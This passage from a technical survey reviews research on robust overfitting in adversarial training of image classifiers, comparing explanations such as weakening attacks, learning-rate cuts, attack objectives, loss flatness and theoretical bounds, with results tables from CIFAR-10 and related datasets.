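PGD computes every perturbation from the network's current weights, so the training images at epoch 150 differ from those at epoch 50 even when the photographs are the same. Robust overfitting might therefore come from how the perturbations change. For example, they may become too weak, or too erratic for the network to learn anything general from them.

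### Do the perturbations decay into noise?

Li, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Overfitting or Underfitting?*, argue that robustness falls because the attack fits the network too badly, rather than because the network fits its data too well. They define a strength gap, the difference between the highest loss within the budget and the loss that the training attack reaches:

G = max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) − L(θ, x + δ_attack, y)

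Training lowers the second loss, either by making the network more robust, which lowers both losses, or by changing the network so that the attack finds weaker perturbations, which widens the gap. The usual training objective contains no term that would close the gap again.

The clearest evidence comes from one-step FGSM training of a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack fell from 44.36% at epoch 20 to 0% at epoch 21, and the strength gap jumped at the same time. Li and colleagues also tested the FGSM perturbations on a separate network trained with PGD. From epoch 21, the perturbations did about as little damage to that network as random noise.

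This is catastrophic overfitting, similar to the collapse Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded. There is less evidence that multi-step attacks stop working during training. With ten-step PGD training, robust accuracy fell gradually, from 47.43% at epoch 30 to 31.71% at epoch 200, and Li and colleagues do not show those perturbations turning into noise. They do show that the gap in loss between five-step and 20-step PGD kept growing during five-step training, but that gap does not measure how many images the five-step attack fails to fool.

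A later experiment suggests that the training attack still works during robust overfitting. In *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network for 1,000 epochs with ten-step PGD. They then attacked its training images using 20 steps and a budget of 16/255, twice the training budget. This attack fooled the network on 34.86% of the images, compared with 78.38% at epoch 60. If the network had only learned to mislead the ten-step attack, the stronger attack should have succeeded far more often.

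Li and colleagues' remedy, APART, trains the attack along with the network. It stores a starting perturbation for every training image and perturbs the input of each block of the network as well as the image.

1. Start from the stored perturbations, and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image and to the input of each block.
2. Move along each gradient by a learned step size.
3. Compute the loss again, then update the weights to lower it and the stored perturbations and step sizes to raise it.

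APART largely avoided the late drop in robustness and took 29 seconds per epoch, compared with 133 for ten-step PGD training. After 30 epochs, its accuracy under 20-step PGD was 49.30%, compared with 47.43% for PGD training. When Li and colleagues perturbed only the image, accuracy was 46.35%. A learned one-step attack on the image is therefore enough to prevent the collapse of FGSM training, but APART's advantage over PGD depends on perturbing the inner layers. Perturbing those layers could help for reasons unrelated to a weak attack.

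### Training new networks on the perturbed images

Even if the perturbations stay strong, they may become harder to learn from. *On Robust Overfitting* (Tian and Mao, 2023) tested this.

1. Run PGD training and save checkpoints along the way.
2. Perturb all the training and test images once against a given checkpoint.
3. Train a new network from a random start on the perturbed training images, without any further attack.
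4. Measure its error on the perturbed test images.

They call the distribution of images perturbed against a checkpoint that checkpoint's induced distribution. Between the 80th and 120th checkpoints, the new networks' test error rose from 3.6% to 23.89% on CIFAR-10 and from 19% to 48.99% on CIFAR-100. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, where robust overfitting began earlier, it rose from 21.65% at the 20th checkpoint to 38.52% at the 60th. Robust overfitting did not occur on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and the error stayed low throughout.

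Dong and colleagues also trained on fixed perturbations from a robust network, but this experiment compares perturbations from different stages of training. The new networks share no weights with the checkpoint, so whatever makes the task harder must be in the images.

The starting error of 3.6% is surprisingly low, since ordinary networks misclassify about 4% of unperturbed CIFAR-10 test images. A likely reason is that PGD uses the correct label to construct each perturbation, even for test images. If the perturbations of cat photographs resemble one another, a new network can recognise a cat photograph partly by its perturbation. Later perturbations may be less alike and so contain less information about the label. This could explain part of the rise in error, but not why it reaches six times the error of ordinary networks on unperturbed images.

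Tian and Mao connect the rise to a property they call local dispersion, which measures how much the result of the attack depends on its starting point. Let Q_t(x + ρ) be the image that PGD produces against checkpoint t when it starts from x + ρ and stays within the budget around x. Then

γ_t(x, y) = E‖Q_t(x + ρ) − Q_t(x + ρ′)‖²

where ρ and ρ′ are two independent random starts within the budget. The dispersion is zero if every start leads to the same perturbed image. If half the starts push a pixel value up by ε and half push it down by ε, that pixel value contributes 2ε². On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the average dispersion rose during PGD training together with the new networks' test error.

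Tian and Mao also prove that, with probability at least 1 − τ, the difference between training and test loss on the induced distribution is at most

(2β/√m)(√(E γ_t) + ε√d) + (2B/√m)(√(½ ln(1/τ)) + 1)

Here m is the number of training images, d the number of input values, β a limit on how fast the loss changes with the input, and B the largest possible loss. The proof assumes that each photograph is a perfectly robust image plus random noise of size up to ε. The bound is smaller when there is less dispersion, because a training image and a test image that differ only in this noise are then close together after the attack.

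Dispersion doesn't change the bound enough to explain the measurements. Each pixel value contributes at most 2ε², so √(E γ_t) is at most √2 · ε√d. Going from no dispersion to the maximum therefore raises the bound by a factor of at most 2.4, while the measured error on CIFAR-10 rose more than sixfold. Something else, such as β, would have to account for the rest.

While dispersion rose, the perturbed images moved closer to the originals. If Δ is the perturbation, its mean squared length is ‖E Δ‖² plus its variance, and the variance is half the dispersion. Since the perturbations got shorter while their variance grew, E Δ, the part that all starts have in common, must have shrunk. Tian and Mao suggest that this happens because the decision boundary becomes more irregular as the network memorises perturbed images. In that case, dispersion would be a result of memorisation, not its cause.

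The only intervention was to change the weight decay in PGD training. More weight decay lowered both the robust generalisation gap and the new networks' error, and less raised both. This does not settle whether one causes the other, because weight decay directly limits how closely a network can fit its training images and so would affect both measurements anyway.

A sequel, *Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training* (Tian and Mao, 2025), looks for the cause in PGD's use of signs. When a derivative crosses zero, its sign flips and the attack's step jumps from +α to −α, so a tiny change in the weights can greatly change the perturbation. Tian and Mao replaced the sign with the smooth function tanh(γx), where γ now sets how steeply the function rises. The smaller γ was, the smaller the gap between training and test error.

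The smoother attack was also weaker, even on the training images, and a network trained against it may not resist ordinary PGD. Earlier sections showed that weakening the training attack by shrinking its budget also reduces overfitting, even when the signs are kept, so this experiment does not isolate the effect of the sign. The accompanying bound for neural networks is uninformative because it contains a factor that at least doubles with every weight update, even when the perturbation does not depend on the weights.

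### Does a lower learning rate upset a balance?

Wang and colleagues describe adversarial training as a game between an attack that raises the loss and a trainer that lowers it. When they kept the learning rate at 0.1, the attack and the trainer balanced, and robust accuracy levelled off on both training and test images without falling later. When they cut the learning rate, at any epoch, robust test accuracy soon began to fall, and it fell further after larger cuts.

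Their explanation relies on non-robust features, which are patterns that help predict the class of ordinary images but that an attack can change within the budget. Suppose an attack adds a faint cat pattern to a photograph of a dog, and the network classifies it as a cat. The network cannot fit many such images at a high learning rate, but at a low one it can draw a more complicated boundary around each image and learn to classify it as a dog despite the cat pattern. It may then wrongly associate the pattern itself with dogs. An attack can then fool the network on a test photograph of a cat by strengthening a cat pattern, without adding features of another class.

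To test the first part, Wang and colleagues collected perturbed training images that the network misclassified at epoch 60, then ran later checkpoints, from epoch 150 on, on them. Without a cut in the learning rate, the later networks classified fewer than 25% correctly. With the cut, they classified most of them correctly, but this improvement did not carry over to test images.

In another test, they added non-robust features to the training set by perturbing the photographs by up to 4/255 in the direction that lowers the loss. They then continued adversarial training for ten epochs from the checkpoint at epoch 100. Robust test accuracy fell more when the added features were stronger, and fell much less when the learning rate stayed high.

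The explanation also predicts that if the network often misclassified dogs as cats on training images before the learning rate cut, it should more often misclassify cats as dogs on test images afterwards. Wang and colleagues found this correlation across pairs of classes, and it grew after the cut and was almost absent without one. The two opposite errors also became closer in frequency. The same patterns appeared when the learning rate followed a cosine or linear decay.

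This is the most specific evidence in the paper, but ordinary memorisation would produce the same pattern. If a network memorises a dog photograph that looks like a cat, it creates a small "dog" region among the cats. Test photographs of cats near that region then become easier to push across a boundary, even if the network has learned nothing about faint cat patterns.

Robust test accuracy can also start to fall without a cut in the learning rate, as it did in the SVHN runs by Rice and colleagues and the long runs by Dong and colleagues.

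The remedy that Wang and colleagues propose, ReBAT, makes the learning-rate cut much smaller. It also uses weight averaging and adds a penalty when the current network's predictions on perturbed images differ from those of the averaged network. The loss becomes

L_CE(f_θ(x + δ), y) + λ · KL(f_θ(x + δ) ‖ f_φ(x + δ))

where L_CE is the cross-entropy, f_θ the current network and f_φ the averaged one. KL measures the difference between two sets of predicted probabilities. The table separates the effects of the cut and the penalty for weight-averaged PreActResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracies are under AutoAttack, in percent, and the fall is in points.

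| Learning rate divided by | Weight λ of the penalty | Best | Last | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 49.89 | 43.83 | 6.06 |
| 10 | 10, then 60 | 50.56 | 48.98 | 1.58 |
| 4 | 0 | 50.38 | 46.95 | 3.43 |
| 4 | 4 | 51.00 | 49.02 | 1.98 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 50.81 | 50.58 | 0.23 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 51.13 | 51.22 | −0.09 |

The smaller cut in the learning rate removes almost all of the fall in robust accuracy. In the experiments by Rice and colleagues, a smaller cut also made the best checkpoint less robust. That doesn't happen here, probably because averaging the weights smooths out the noise of large updates, which is otherwise one of the benefits of lowering the learning rate.

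ReBAT also worked on a Wide ResNet-34-10, whose robust accuracy was 54.78% at the best checkpoint and 54.80% at the last. With CutMix, training a PreActResNet-18 for 500 epochs instead of 200 raised its final accuracy from 50.22% to 51.32%.

At epoch 200, robust accuracy on the training images was over 80% with PGD training and about 65% with ReBAT. ReBAT therefore seems to work by keeping the network from fitting its perturbed training images so closely. This is evidence that memorisation plays a role, but it does not show that the harm comes from non-robust features in particular.

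### A different objective for the attack

In the usual method, the attack raises the same cross-entropy loss that training lowers. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that this is a mistake. Training can use cross-entropy in place of the classification error because cross-entropy, suitably scaled, is never smaller than the error, so a low loss guarantees a low error. This reasoning doesn't justify using cross-entropy for the attack, because a high loss does not guarantee a wrong answer.

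For example, suppose there are ten classes and the attack can choose between two perturbations. The first gives the correct class a probability of 0.109 and every other class 0.099. The second gives the correct class 0.49 and one wrong class 0.51. Only the second causes a misclassification, but the first has the higher cross-entropy loss (2.22 compared with 0.71), so an attack that maximises cross-entropy chooses the first.

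Robey and colleagues instead have the attack maximise the negative margin,

M_j(x + δ) = z_j(x + δ) − z_y(x + δ)

where z_y is the score of the correct class and z_j the score of a wrong class j. A positive margin for any j means that the network misclassifies the image. Their attack, BETA (Best Targeted Attack), searches for the perturbation that maximises M_j for each wrong class separately, then keeps the one with the highest margin. Training, called BETA-AT, lowers the cross-entropy on that perturbed image. With ten classes there are nine searches per image, so each step of the attack takes about nine times as much computation as a step of PGD.

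BETA worked very well for measuring robustness. On nine highly robust published networks, running it for 30 steps from a single start gave accuracies within 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack's.

A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD showed the usual late fall in robust accuracy, but one trained with ten-step BETA-AT did not. The table gives robust accuracies in percent at the best and last checkpoints. APGD is AutoAttack's self-adjusting version of PGD.

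| Training attack | Under 10-step PGD | Under 10-step BETA | Under APGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 46.74 → 39.90 | 43.64 → 40.21 | 44.36 → 42.62 |
| BETA, 5 steps | 44.02 → 43.22 | 42.62 → 42.61 | 41.44 → 41.02 |
| BETA, 10 steps | 45.67 → 45.39 | 44.54 → 44.36 | 44.32 → 44.12 |
| BETA, 20 steps | 49.96 → 48.67 | 46.91 → 45.90 | 45.27 → 45.25 |

Robey and colleagues conclude that the wrong attack objective causes robust overfitting and that BETA-AT eliminates it. BETA-AT does shrink the fall in robust accuracy, although with 20 steps about one point remained under two of the three attacks. It is less clear how large a fall BETA-AT prevented, because the fall for PGD training is 6.8 points under PGD but only 1.7 under APGD. The last PGD-trained checkpoint also appears more robust under APGD than under PGD, which is odd because APGD is normally the stronger attack.

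The PGD-trained network was also unusually weak. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, a similar network trained with PGD had 52.51% accuracy under 20-step PGD at its best checkpoint and 46.20% at its last. Ten-step BETA-AT ended at about 45% under both 10-step and 40-step PGD. The set-ups differ, but a network trained with BETA-AT seems to end up no more robust than one that has fully overfitted in other experiments. Its robustness may fall so little partly because its peak was low.

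The proposed cause also does not explain when robust test accuracy falls. Cross-entropy is an imperfect attack objective from the first epoch, yet robust test accuracy rises for about a hundred epochs before it falls. Training with enough generated images eliminated the fall without any such correction to the attack. A poor attack objective could make overfitting worse when data is limited, but it does not seem to cause the fall by itself.

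A useful further test would be to attack the training images of an overfitted PGD-trained network with BETA. If the explanation is right, BETA should succeed on many of them. If the network resists BETA on its training images but not on its test images, a better attack objective would not reveal anything that PGD had missed.

### Training with a stronger attack

As a network becomes more robust, an attack with a fixed budget becomes weaker relative to it, even if the attack works perfectly. *Strength-Adaptive Adversarial Training* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) therefore lets the budget grow. For each image, the attack starts with a budget of zero and raises it by 2/255 at a time, taking three PGD steps at each size, until the image's loss reaches a set minimum or the budget reaches its maximum.

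With a minimum loss of 1.5 and a maximum budget of 14/255, robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell 2.15 points from the best checkpoint to the last, compared with 5.35 points for ordinary PGD training. The best checkpoint was about as robust as with ordinary training (48.61% against 48.23%), but final clean accuracy was lower, at 77.44% instead of 83.89%. Raising the maximum budget to 20/255 reduced the fall to 1.02 points but also lowered the best robust accuracy to 45.96%.

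Wang and colleagues tried a simpler change, raising the budget once after the learning-rate cut and keeping it there. They used more PGD steps for larger budgets and tested every network at 8/255. The table shows AutoAttack results for weight-averaged PreActResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10.

| Training budget after the cut | Best | Last | Fall in points | Last clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
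| 8/255 | 49.89% | 43.83% | 6.06 | 84.94% |
| 10/255 | 50.89% | 46.13% | 4.76 | 82.48% |
| 12/255 | 50.99% | 47.66% | 3.33 | 80.25% |
| 14/255 | 50.28% | 48.53% | 1.75 | 76.70% |
| 16/255 | 49.58% | 48.53% | 1.05 | 73.11% |

The fall in robust accuracy shrinks with every increase in the perturbation budget, presumably because stronger perturbations are harder to memorise. But even the best final robust accuracy, 48.53%, is lower than the 49.89% that early stopping gives at the usual budget, and clean accuracy is much lower too. Combining a moderate increase with early stopping works better. At 12/255, the best checkpoint gained 1.1 points of robust accuracy, though its clean accuracy was 78.17% instead of 83.50%.

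Wang and colleagues also varied the strength of the attack over whole training runs, up to a budget of 20/255. The fall in robust test accuracy grew with the budget up to about 10/255 and then shrank. They attribute this to weak attacks leaving few non-robust features to memorise and very strong ones preventing the network from memorising them.

Part of the improvement in the table may come from testing at a smaller budget than was used in training. A network trained at 16/255 can lose some robustness before its accuracy against an 8/255 attack falls. When Wei and colleagues trained and tested at the same budget, networks lost about the same share of their robust accuracy at 16/255 as at 8/255. Testing the networks in the table at their own training budgets would show how much of the fall in robust accuracy the stronger training attack prevented and how much it only moved to larger perturbations.

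## Does it matter how flat the loss is around the trained weights?

Training may end at weights where the loss on perturbed images is flat, or at weights where it is sharp, meaning that a small change to the weights raises it greatly. Sharpness could cause robust overfitting because the training and test losses are slightly different functions of the weights. Suppose the training loss near its minimum is ½aθ² for a single weight θ, and the test loss is the same curve shifted sideways by 0.1. At the training minimum, the test loss is 0.005 if the curvature a is 1, but 0.5 if a is 100.

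### Adversarial weight perturbation

Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, checked whether the loss becomes sharper as robust test accuracy falls. They moved the weights of a PreActResNet-18 in random directions and recomputed the PGD attack for each new set of weights. Earlier studies had found no clear connection, but they had reused images perturbed against the original weights, which underestimates the loss. Up to the best checkpoint, at epoch 103, the loss was flat and the robust generalisation gap was small. After that, the loss became sharper and the gap grew, reaching 41 points by epoch 200.

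Their remedy, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), trains the network to keep its loss low even when its weights change slightly in the worst direction. The objective adds a second maximisation to adversarial training:

min over θ of max over v of (1/N) Σᵢ [ max over ‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ + v, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) ]

Here v is the change to the weights. In each layer, its length is at most γ times the length of that layer's weights, where γ is usually 0.005 or 0.01. For each batch, training works as follows.

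1. Attack the images with ten steps of PGD, using the current weights θ.
2. Take one step on the weights in the direction that most raises the batch's average loss on those perturbed images. This step is v.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss at θ + v and make the usual weight update.
4. Subtract v again.

The update therefore starts from θ but uses the gradient at θ + v. The extra step adds about 8% to the training time. Unlike an attack on one image, which affects only that image's loss, v affects the losses of the whole batch.

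The table compares plain PGD training with AWP for a PreActResNet-18, using robust accuracy under 20-step PGD at the best and last checkpoints.

| Dataset and norm | PGD training | Fall in points | With AWP | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 52.79% → 44.44% | 8.35 | 55.39% → 54.73% | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 27.22% → 20.82% | 6.40 | 30.71% → 30.28% | 0.43 |
| SVHN, ℓ∞ | 53.36% → 44.49% | 8.87 | 59.12% → 55.87% | 3.25 |
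| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 69.15% → 65.93% | 3.22 | 72.69% → 72.08% | 0.61 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ2 | 41.33% → 35.27% | 6.06 | 45.60% → 44.66% | 0.94 |
| SVHN, ℓ2 | 66.87% → 65.03% | 1.84 | 72.57% → 67.73% | 4.84 |

AWP improved both checkpoints in every row and nearly removed the fall on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It worked less well on SVHN, where the fall grew under ℓ2 because the peak rose more than the final accuracy did. AWP also helped under AutoAttack, though less for PGD training than for TRADES. With a Wide ResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10, it raised best robust accuracy from 52.60% to 54.04% for PGD training and from 53.08% to 56.17% for TRADES.

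The same experiments show that a network with a flatter loss is not always more robust. Among the methods that Wu, Xia and Wang compared, early stopping gave the flattest loss but not the highest robust accuracy, because it ended training when robust accuracy on the training images was only about 60%. Raising γ to 0.02 made the loss flatter still and narrowed the gap, but robust accuracy fell on both training and test images. Random changes to the weights flattened the loss only when they were at least 0.6 times as large as the weights. Changes that large made the network hard to train, and robust test accuracy fell.

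Wu, Xia and Wang also justify AWP with a PAC-Bayes bound, an upper limit on the test error of a network with random noise added to its weights. The bound is the sum of the training error, the average rise in that error due to the noise, and a penalty that grows as the noise shrinks. A PreActResNet-18 has about 11 million weights. If it is trained on 50,000 images, the penalty alone exceeds 1, the largest possible error, unless the noise is about 40 times as large as the weights. The bound therefore cannot explain why it helps to protect a network against 1% changes in its weights.

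### Measuring flatness across many methods

Plots of the loss in random directions are hard to compare by eye. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, replaced them with two numbers, both higher for a sharper network. The average-case measure is

E over v of [ max over δ of L(θ + v, x + δ, y) ] − max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)

averaged over 1,000 test images. It draws ten random changes v, each up to half as large as the weights in every layer, and attacks the images afresh after each change. The worst-case measure replaces the average over v with a maximum, and searches for the weight change and the image perturbations together. Since the loss rises so fast in the worst direction, Stutz and colleagues limited these changes to 0.075% of each layer's weights when comparing methods.

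They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs. With plain PGD training, robust overfitting began at about epoch 60, and both measures then rose along with robust test loss. Across all their models, the average-case measure had a correlation of 0.85 with robust test loss, compared with 0.54 for the worst-case measure. The correlation was 0.27 when they measured average-case sharpness on clean images instead. Networks whose robust loss differed little between the best and last checkpoints also tended to be flatter.

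### Why rescaling the weights can change the answer

Rescaling the layers of a ReLU network can change its measured flatness without changing its function, as an earlier section explained. This is even easier with a layer followed by batch normalisation, which rescales the layer's outputs to a standard range, because multiplying the layer's weights by any positive constant has almost no effect on the output. If the weights double, a weight change of a given size matters half as much, and the second derivatives of the loss with respect to those weights shrink to a quarter.

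Stutz and colleagues confirmed this on a trained network. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the weights, was 1,990. It dropped to 505 when they doubled the convolutional layers' weights and rose to 7,936 when they halved them, although robust error stayed at 62.8%. Their measures avoid the problem by limiting v relative to the size of each layer's weights, so the permitted change doubles when the weights do. The worst-case measure was 6.48 for the original network and 6.49 and 6.50 for the rescaled ones. The average-case measure varied between 1.21 and 1.36, and they attribute this variation to random sampling.

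This correction does not remove the effect of confidence. Suppose a network misclassifies an image by a score difference of 1 between two classes, and a weight change widens the difference to 1.5. The cross-entropy loss rises from 1.31 to 1.70. Multiplying the last layer by four makes all the scores four times as large. The network still makes the same decisions, but its loss on this image is now 4.02, and the same relative weight change raises it to 6.00. The loss has about tripled, and the network looks about five times as sharp because the weight change raises the loss by about five times as much.

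Part of the 0.85 correlation may therefore come from confidence. Robust test loss in the overfitted networks reached about 4, well above the 2.30 a network would get by giving all ten classes equal probability. At such levels, lowering a network's confidence reduces the loss a lot but corrects few wrong answers.

### Flat networks that are not the most robust

The next table shows some of the methods in the comparison by Stutz and colleagues. Entropy-SGD is an optimiser designed to find flat regions, label noise gives some training images random labels, and SiLU is a smooth replacement for ReLU. Robust errors are percentages, and the test errors were measured with AutoAttack.

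| Method | Average-case sharpness | Worst-case sharpness | Training error at end | Test error, early stopping → end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 1.21 | 6.48 | 10.7 | 54.6 → 62.8 |
| SiLU | 1.71 | 4.20 | 5.6 | 53.7 → 60.0 |
| Weight averaging | 1.28 | 5.98 | 10.0 | 53.0 → 60.0 |
| Label smoothing | 0.65 | 2.72 | 8.0 | 54.0 → 61.2 |
| TRADES | 0.57 | 2.25 | 15.8 | 53.4 → 56.7 |
| Entropy-SGD | 0.28 | 1.80 | 46.1 | 56.9 → 58.6 |
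| Label noise | 0.33 | 0.93 | 30.0 | 55.5 → 56.2 |
| AWP | 0.35 | 2.68 | 43.1 | 53.6 → 54.3 |
| AutoAugment | 0.49 | 0.69 | 47.9 | 53.5 → 54.0 |
| Extra unlabelled images | 0.32 | 1.20 | 43.2 | 48.9 → 48.9 |

Small differences in the table mean little, because the test errors come from 1,000 images and retraining the PGD network changed its worst-case sharpness from about 6.5 to 5.1. The larger differences are more useful. Label smoothing nearly halved average-case sharpness, yet robust error still rose by 7.2 points, compared with 8.2 for plain PGD training. Entropy-SGD gave the flattest network in the average case, but five other methods had lower final error. AWP, which trains against the worst weight changes, ended with higher worst-case sharpness than AutoAugment, which changes only the images.

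Training error separates the methods more clearly than sharpness does. Every method with a rise of less than two points had a training error of at least 30%, while label smoothing, which also gave a fairly flat loss, had a training error of only 8%. The successful methods may work by keeping the network from fitting its perturbed training images closely, and the flatter loss may be a result of that. When Stutz and colleagues varied the settings of individual methods, less overfitting also generally came with a higher loss on the training images.

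### Averaging the weights

Late in training, the weights tend to oscillate around a minimum, so their average should lie nearer its centre. Weight averaging keeps a running average θ̄ and updates it after every training step:

θ̄ ← τθ̄ + (1 − τ)θ

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training with Stochastic Weight Average*, gave a different reason for averaging weights. Combining several networks often reduces overfitting, but adversarially training each one takes a lot of compute, and it is unclear whether to attack the individual networks or the combination. An attack on the individual networks is not the best attack on the combination, while an attack on the combination is too weak for the individual networks. Averaging the weights from a single run gives some of the benefit of several networks without this problem.

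Averaging the weights often improves robustness. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022), it raised a Wide ResNet-34-10's accuracy under AutoAttack from 51.35% to 53.98% with PGD training. But it lowered accuracy from 50.95% to 48.94% with MART, a variant that gives extra weight to misclassified images.

But averaging alone does not reliably prevent the fall, as the runs by Rebuffi and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues also showed. Stutz and colleagues found that it lowered robust error both with early stopping and at the end of training, but the loss was no flatter than with plain PGD training. One reason averaging may not prevent the fall is that the average covers so few updates. With the largest τ they tried, 0.9975, it covers roughly the last 400, or about one epoch, so it will overfit soon after the network does.

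### Combining averaging with self-distillation

*Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) combines weight averaging with soft labels from self-distillation. According to AI-SCHOLAR's *A Smoothing Method For Robust Overfitting Suppression*, the training loss has three parts: the usual adversarial loss, a term for matching the predictions of an adversarially trained teacher, and a term for matching those of an ordinarily trained teacher. The combination made the loss flatter, and across five datasets it raised clean accuracy by 3.72 to 6.68 points and robust accuracy by 0.22 to 2.03 points.

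Chen and colleagues found both the averaging and the ordinary teacher essential, but Dong and colleagues disagreed after re-examining the components. The full combination left almost no fall in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, though it did not remove the fall on SVHN. However, self-distillation with tuned labels was enough by itself. The benefit of averaging depended on when it started and how quickly it discarded old weights, so averaging may have compensated for poorly tuned labels. Flatness may still play a role, because soft labels also reduce confidence, which makes the loss flatter.

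### Consistency with an averaged teacher

An averaged network can also serve as the teacher during the same run. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (Wu, Wang and Chen, 2023) used such a teacher to replace the one-hot labels with softer ones, which cut the fall on CIFAR-10 from 5.62 to 3.2 points.

*Alleviating Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training With Consistency Regularization* keeps the one-hot labels and instead adds a penalty equal to the difference between the current network's prediction on a perturbed image and the averaged teacher's prediction on the clean image. ReBAT uses the perturbed image for both networks. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the consistency penalty raised robust accuracy by 4 points under ten-step PGD and by 3.79 under AutoAttack, and narrowed the robust generalisation gap by 24.64 points.

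The paper also tested the penalty without averaging, using the current network as its own teacher. The robust generalisation gap still shrank, and the loss around the last checkpoint was flatter than with plain PGD training. A penalty on squared differences between predictions worked better than one on KL divergence but lowered clean accuracy more. These runs neither perturbed nor averaged the weights, so changing the training objective alone can flatten the loss.

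### Does sharpness cause the fall?

AWP provides the best evidence that flatness matters. It keeps the images, labels and type of attack the same and only makes training guard against small changes to the weights, yet it removes most of the fall in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. According to *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022), AWP helps mainly by suppressing robust overfitting, because small weight perturbations raise the best robust accuracy only somewhat and large ones lower it considerably.

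However, AWP also makes the training images much harder to fit. In the comparison by Stutz and colleagues, robust training error was 43.1% with AWP and 10.7% without it. MLCAT nearly removed the fall by choosing weight perturbations that raise only the losses of images the network already fits well, which again suggests that the fall depends on how closely the network fits individual images. Memorising a hard image probably requires a precise combination of weights that a small change would undo. Sharpness would then be a sign of memorisation, and would accompany the fall without causing it.

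Memorisation seems a more likely explanation for robust overfitting than sharpness. Label smoothing made the loss flatter, but most of the fall in robust accuracy remained, and random weight perturbations made the loss flatter without improving robustness. Sharpness could still make the overfitting worse once memorisation has begun.

One could separate the two by training networks to the same robust accuracy on the training images but different degrees of flatness, then comparing how far their robust test accuracy falls. Another test could use the students of the confident and uncertain teachers in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*. If sharpness is a cause, the confident teacher's students should become sharper before their robust test accuracy starts to fall, and AWP should protect them even when they still memorise the unlearnable images.

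## What has been proved about why robustness is lost?

A proof can isolate a single cause of robust overfitting, which experiments on real networks rarely do because they change many things at once. But the proofs only cover models far simpler than a Wide ResNet, and many describe only the end of training. Robust test accuracy rises and then falls during training, so a theorem about the end can explain why a trained network resists attacks better on its training images than on new ones, but not why it was more robust a hundred epochs earlier.

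### Why robust learning can need more data

A network can lack robustness because it has seen too few examples. *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Li and Li, 2025) cites theorems from 2018 onward showing that robust classification can need more training data than ordinary classification.

An invented example shows why. Each input has 10,000 values, and each value is +1 in one class or −1 in the other, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 5. The classifier's weights are the average of the training inputs, after the signs of the second class's inputs are reversed. An attack may change each value by 0.5.

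| Training examples | Error on clean inputs | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.1% | almost 100% |
| 4 | close to 0 | about 71% |
| 9 | close to 0 | about 1% |
| 25 | close to 0 | close to 0 |

With one training example, the weights are mostly noise. The effects of this noise largely cancel on a clean input but add up under attack, as in the linear score described earlier. Averaging over more examples reduces the noise.

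For regression, where the label is a number, Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, worked out the smallest error that any method can guarantee under attack. Up to constants, it is

r^(2 min(1, s)) + n^(−2s/(2s + d))

where r is the largest Euclidean length of the perturbation, n the number of training examples, d the number of input values and s the smoothness of the true function (roughly, how many derivatives it has). The second term is the usual cost of limited data, and it is the same without an attack. The first term does not shrink with more data. In this setting an attack therefore raises the error without slowing down learning, but the theorem keeps d fixed while n grows, and its constants may depend heavily on d. In the invented example, d was much larger than n.

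### Overfitting without wrong labels

*Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues, 2021) proved that fitting the training data too closely can reduce robustness even when every label is right. According to the label-noise theory, by contrast, robust overfitting occurs because perturbations make some training labels wrong.

Their first theorem is about linear regression. The inputs consist of d independent normal values, and the label is exactly y = θ*·x, where the true weights θ* have length 1. Ridge regression chooses the weights θ that minimise

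(1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − θ·xᵢ)² + λ‖θ‖²

When d is larger than n, many choices of θ fit the training data perfectly. As λ shrinks to zero, ridge regression approaches the shortest of them, which is also where gradient descent without a penalty ends. Larger values of λ correspond to stopping gradient descent earlier. The attack may move x by up to ε, but only at right angles to θ*, so the correct answer never changes.

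The learned weights can be wrong in two ways. Let a be the squared error in the part of θ that lies along θ*, and b the squared length of the part at right angles to it. The average squared error is a + b on clean inputs, and under attack it is

a + (1 + ε²)b + √((8ε²/π) · b(a + b))

The attack makes b more costly than a. Donhauser and colleagues used random matrix theory to find the limits of a and b as d and n grow in a fixed ratio. For d/n = 2 and ε = 0.4, their formulas give:

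| Penalty λ | a | b | Clean error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.766 |
| 0.2 | 0.330 | 0.188 | 0.517 | 0.746 |

Removing the penalty lowers the clean error and raises the error under attack. Rice and colleagues saw the same combination late in training on CIFAR-10. In the regression model, though, the effect is small, and the training inputs are unperturbed. At d/n = 8, the perfect fit has an error of 1.09 under attack, which is worse than always predicting zero.

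Their second theorem does cover adversarial training, for a linear classifier with logistic loss and a limit on the change to each input value. As λ shrinks to zero, the classifier approaches the one with the largest robust margin, which is

minᵢ [yᵢ(θ·xᵢ) − ε‖θ‖₁] / ‖θ‖₂

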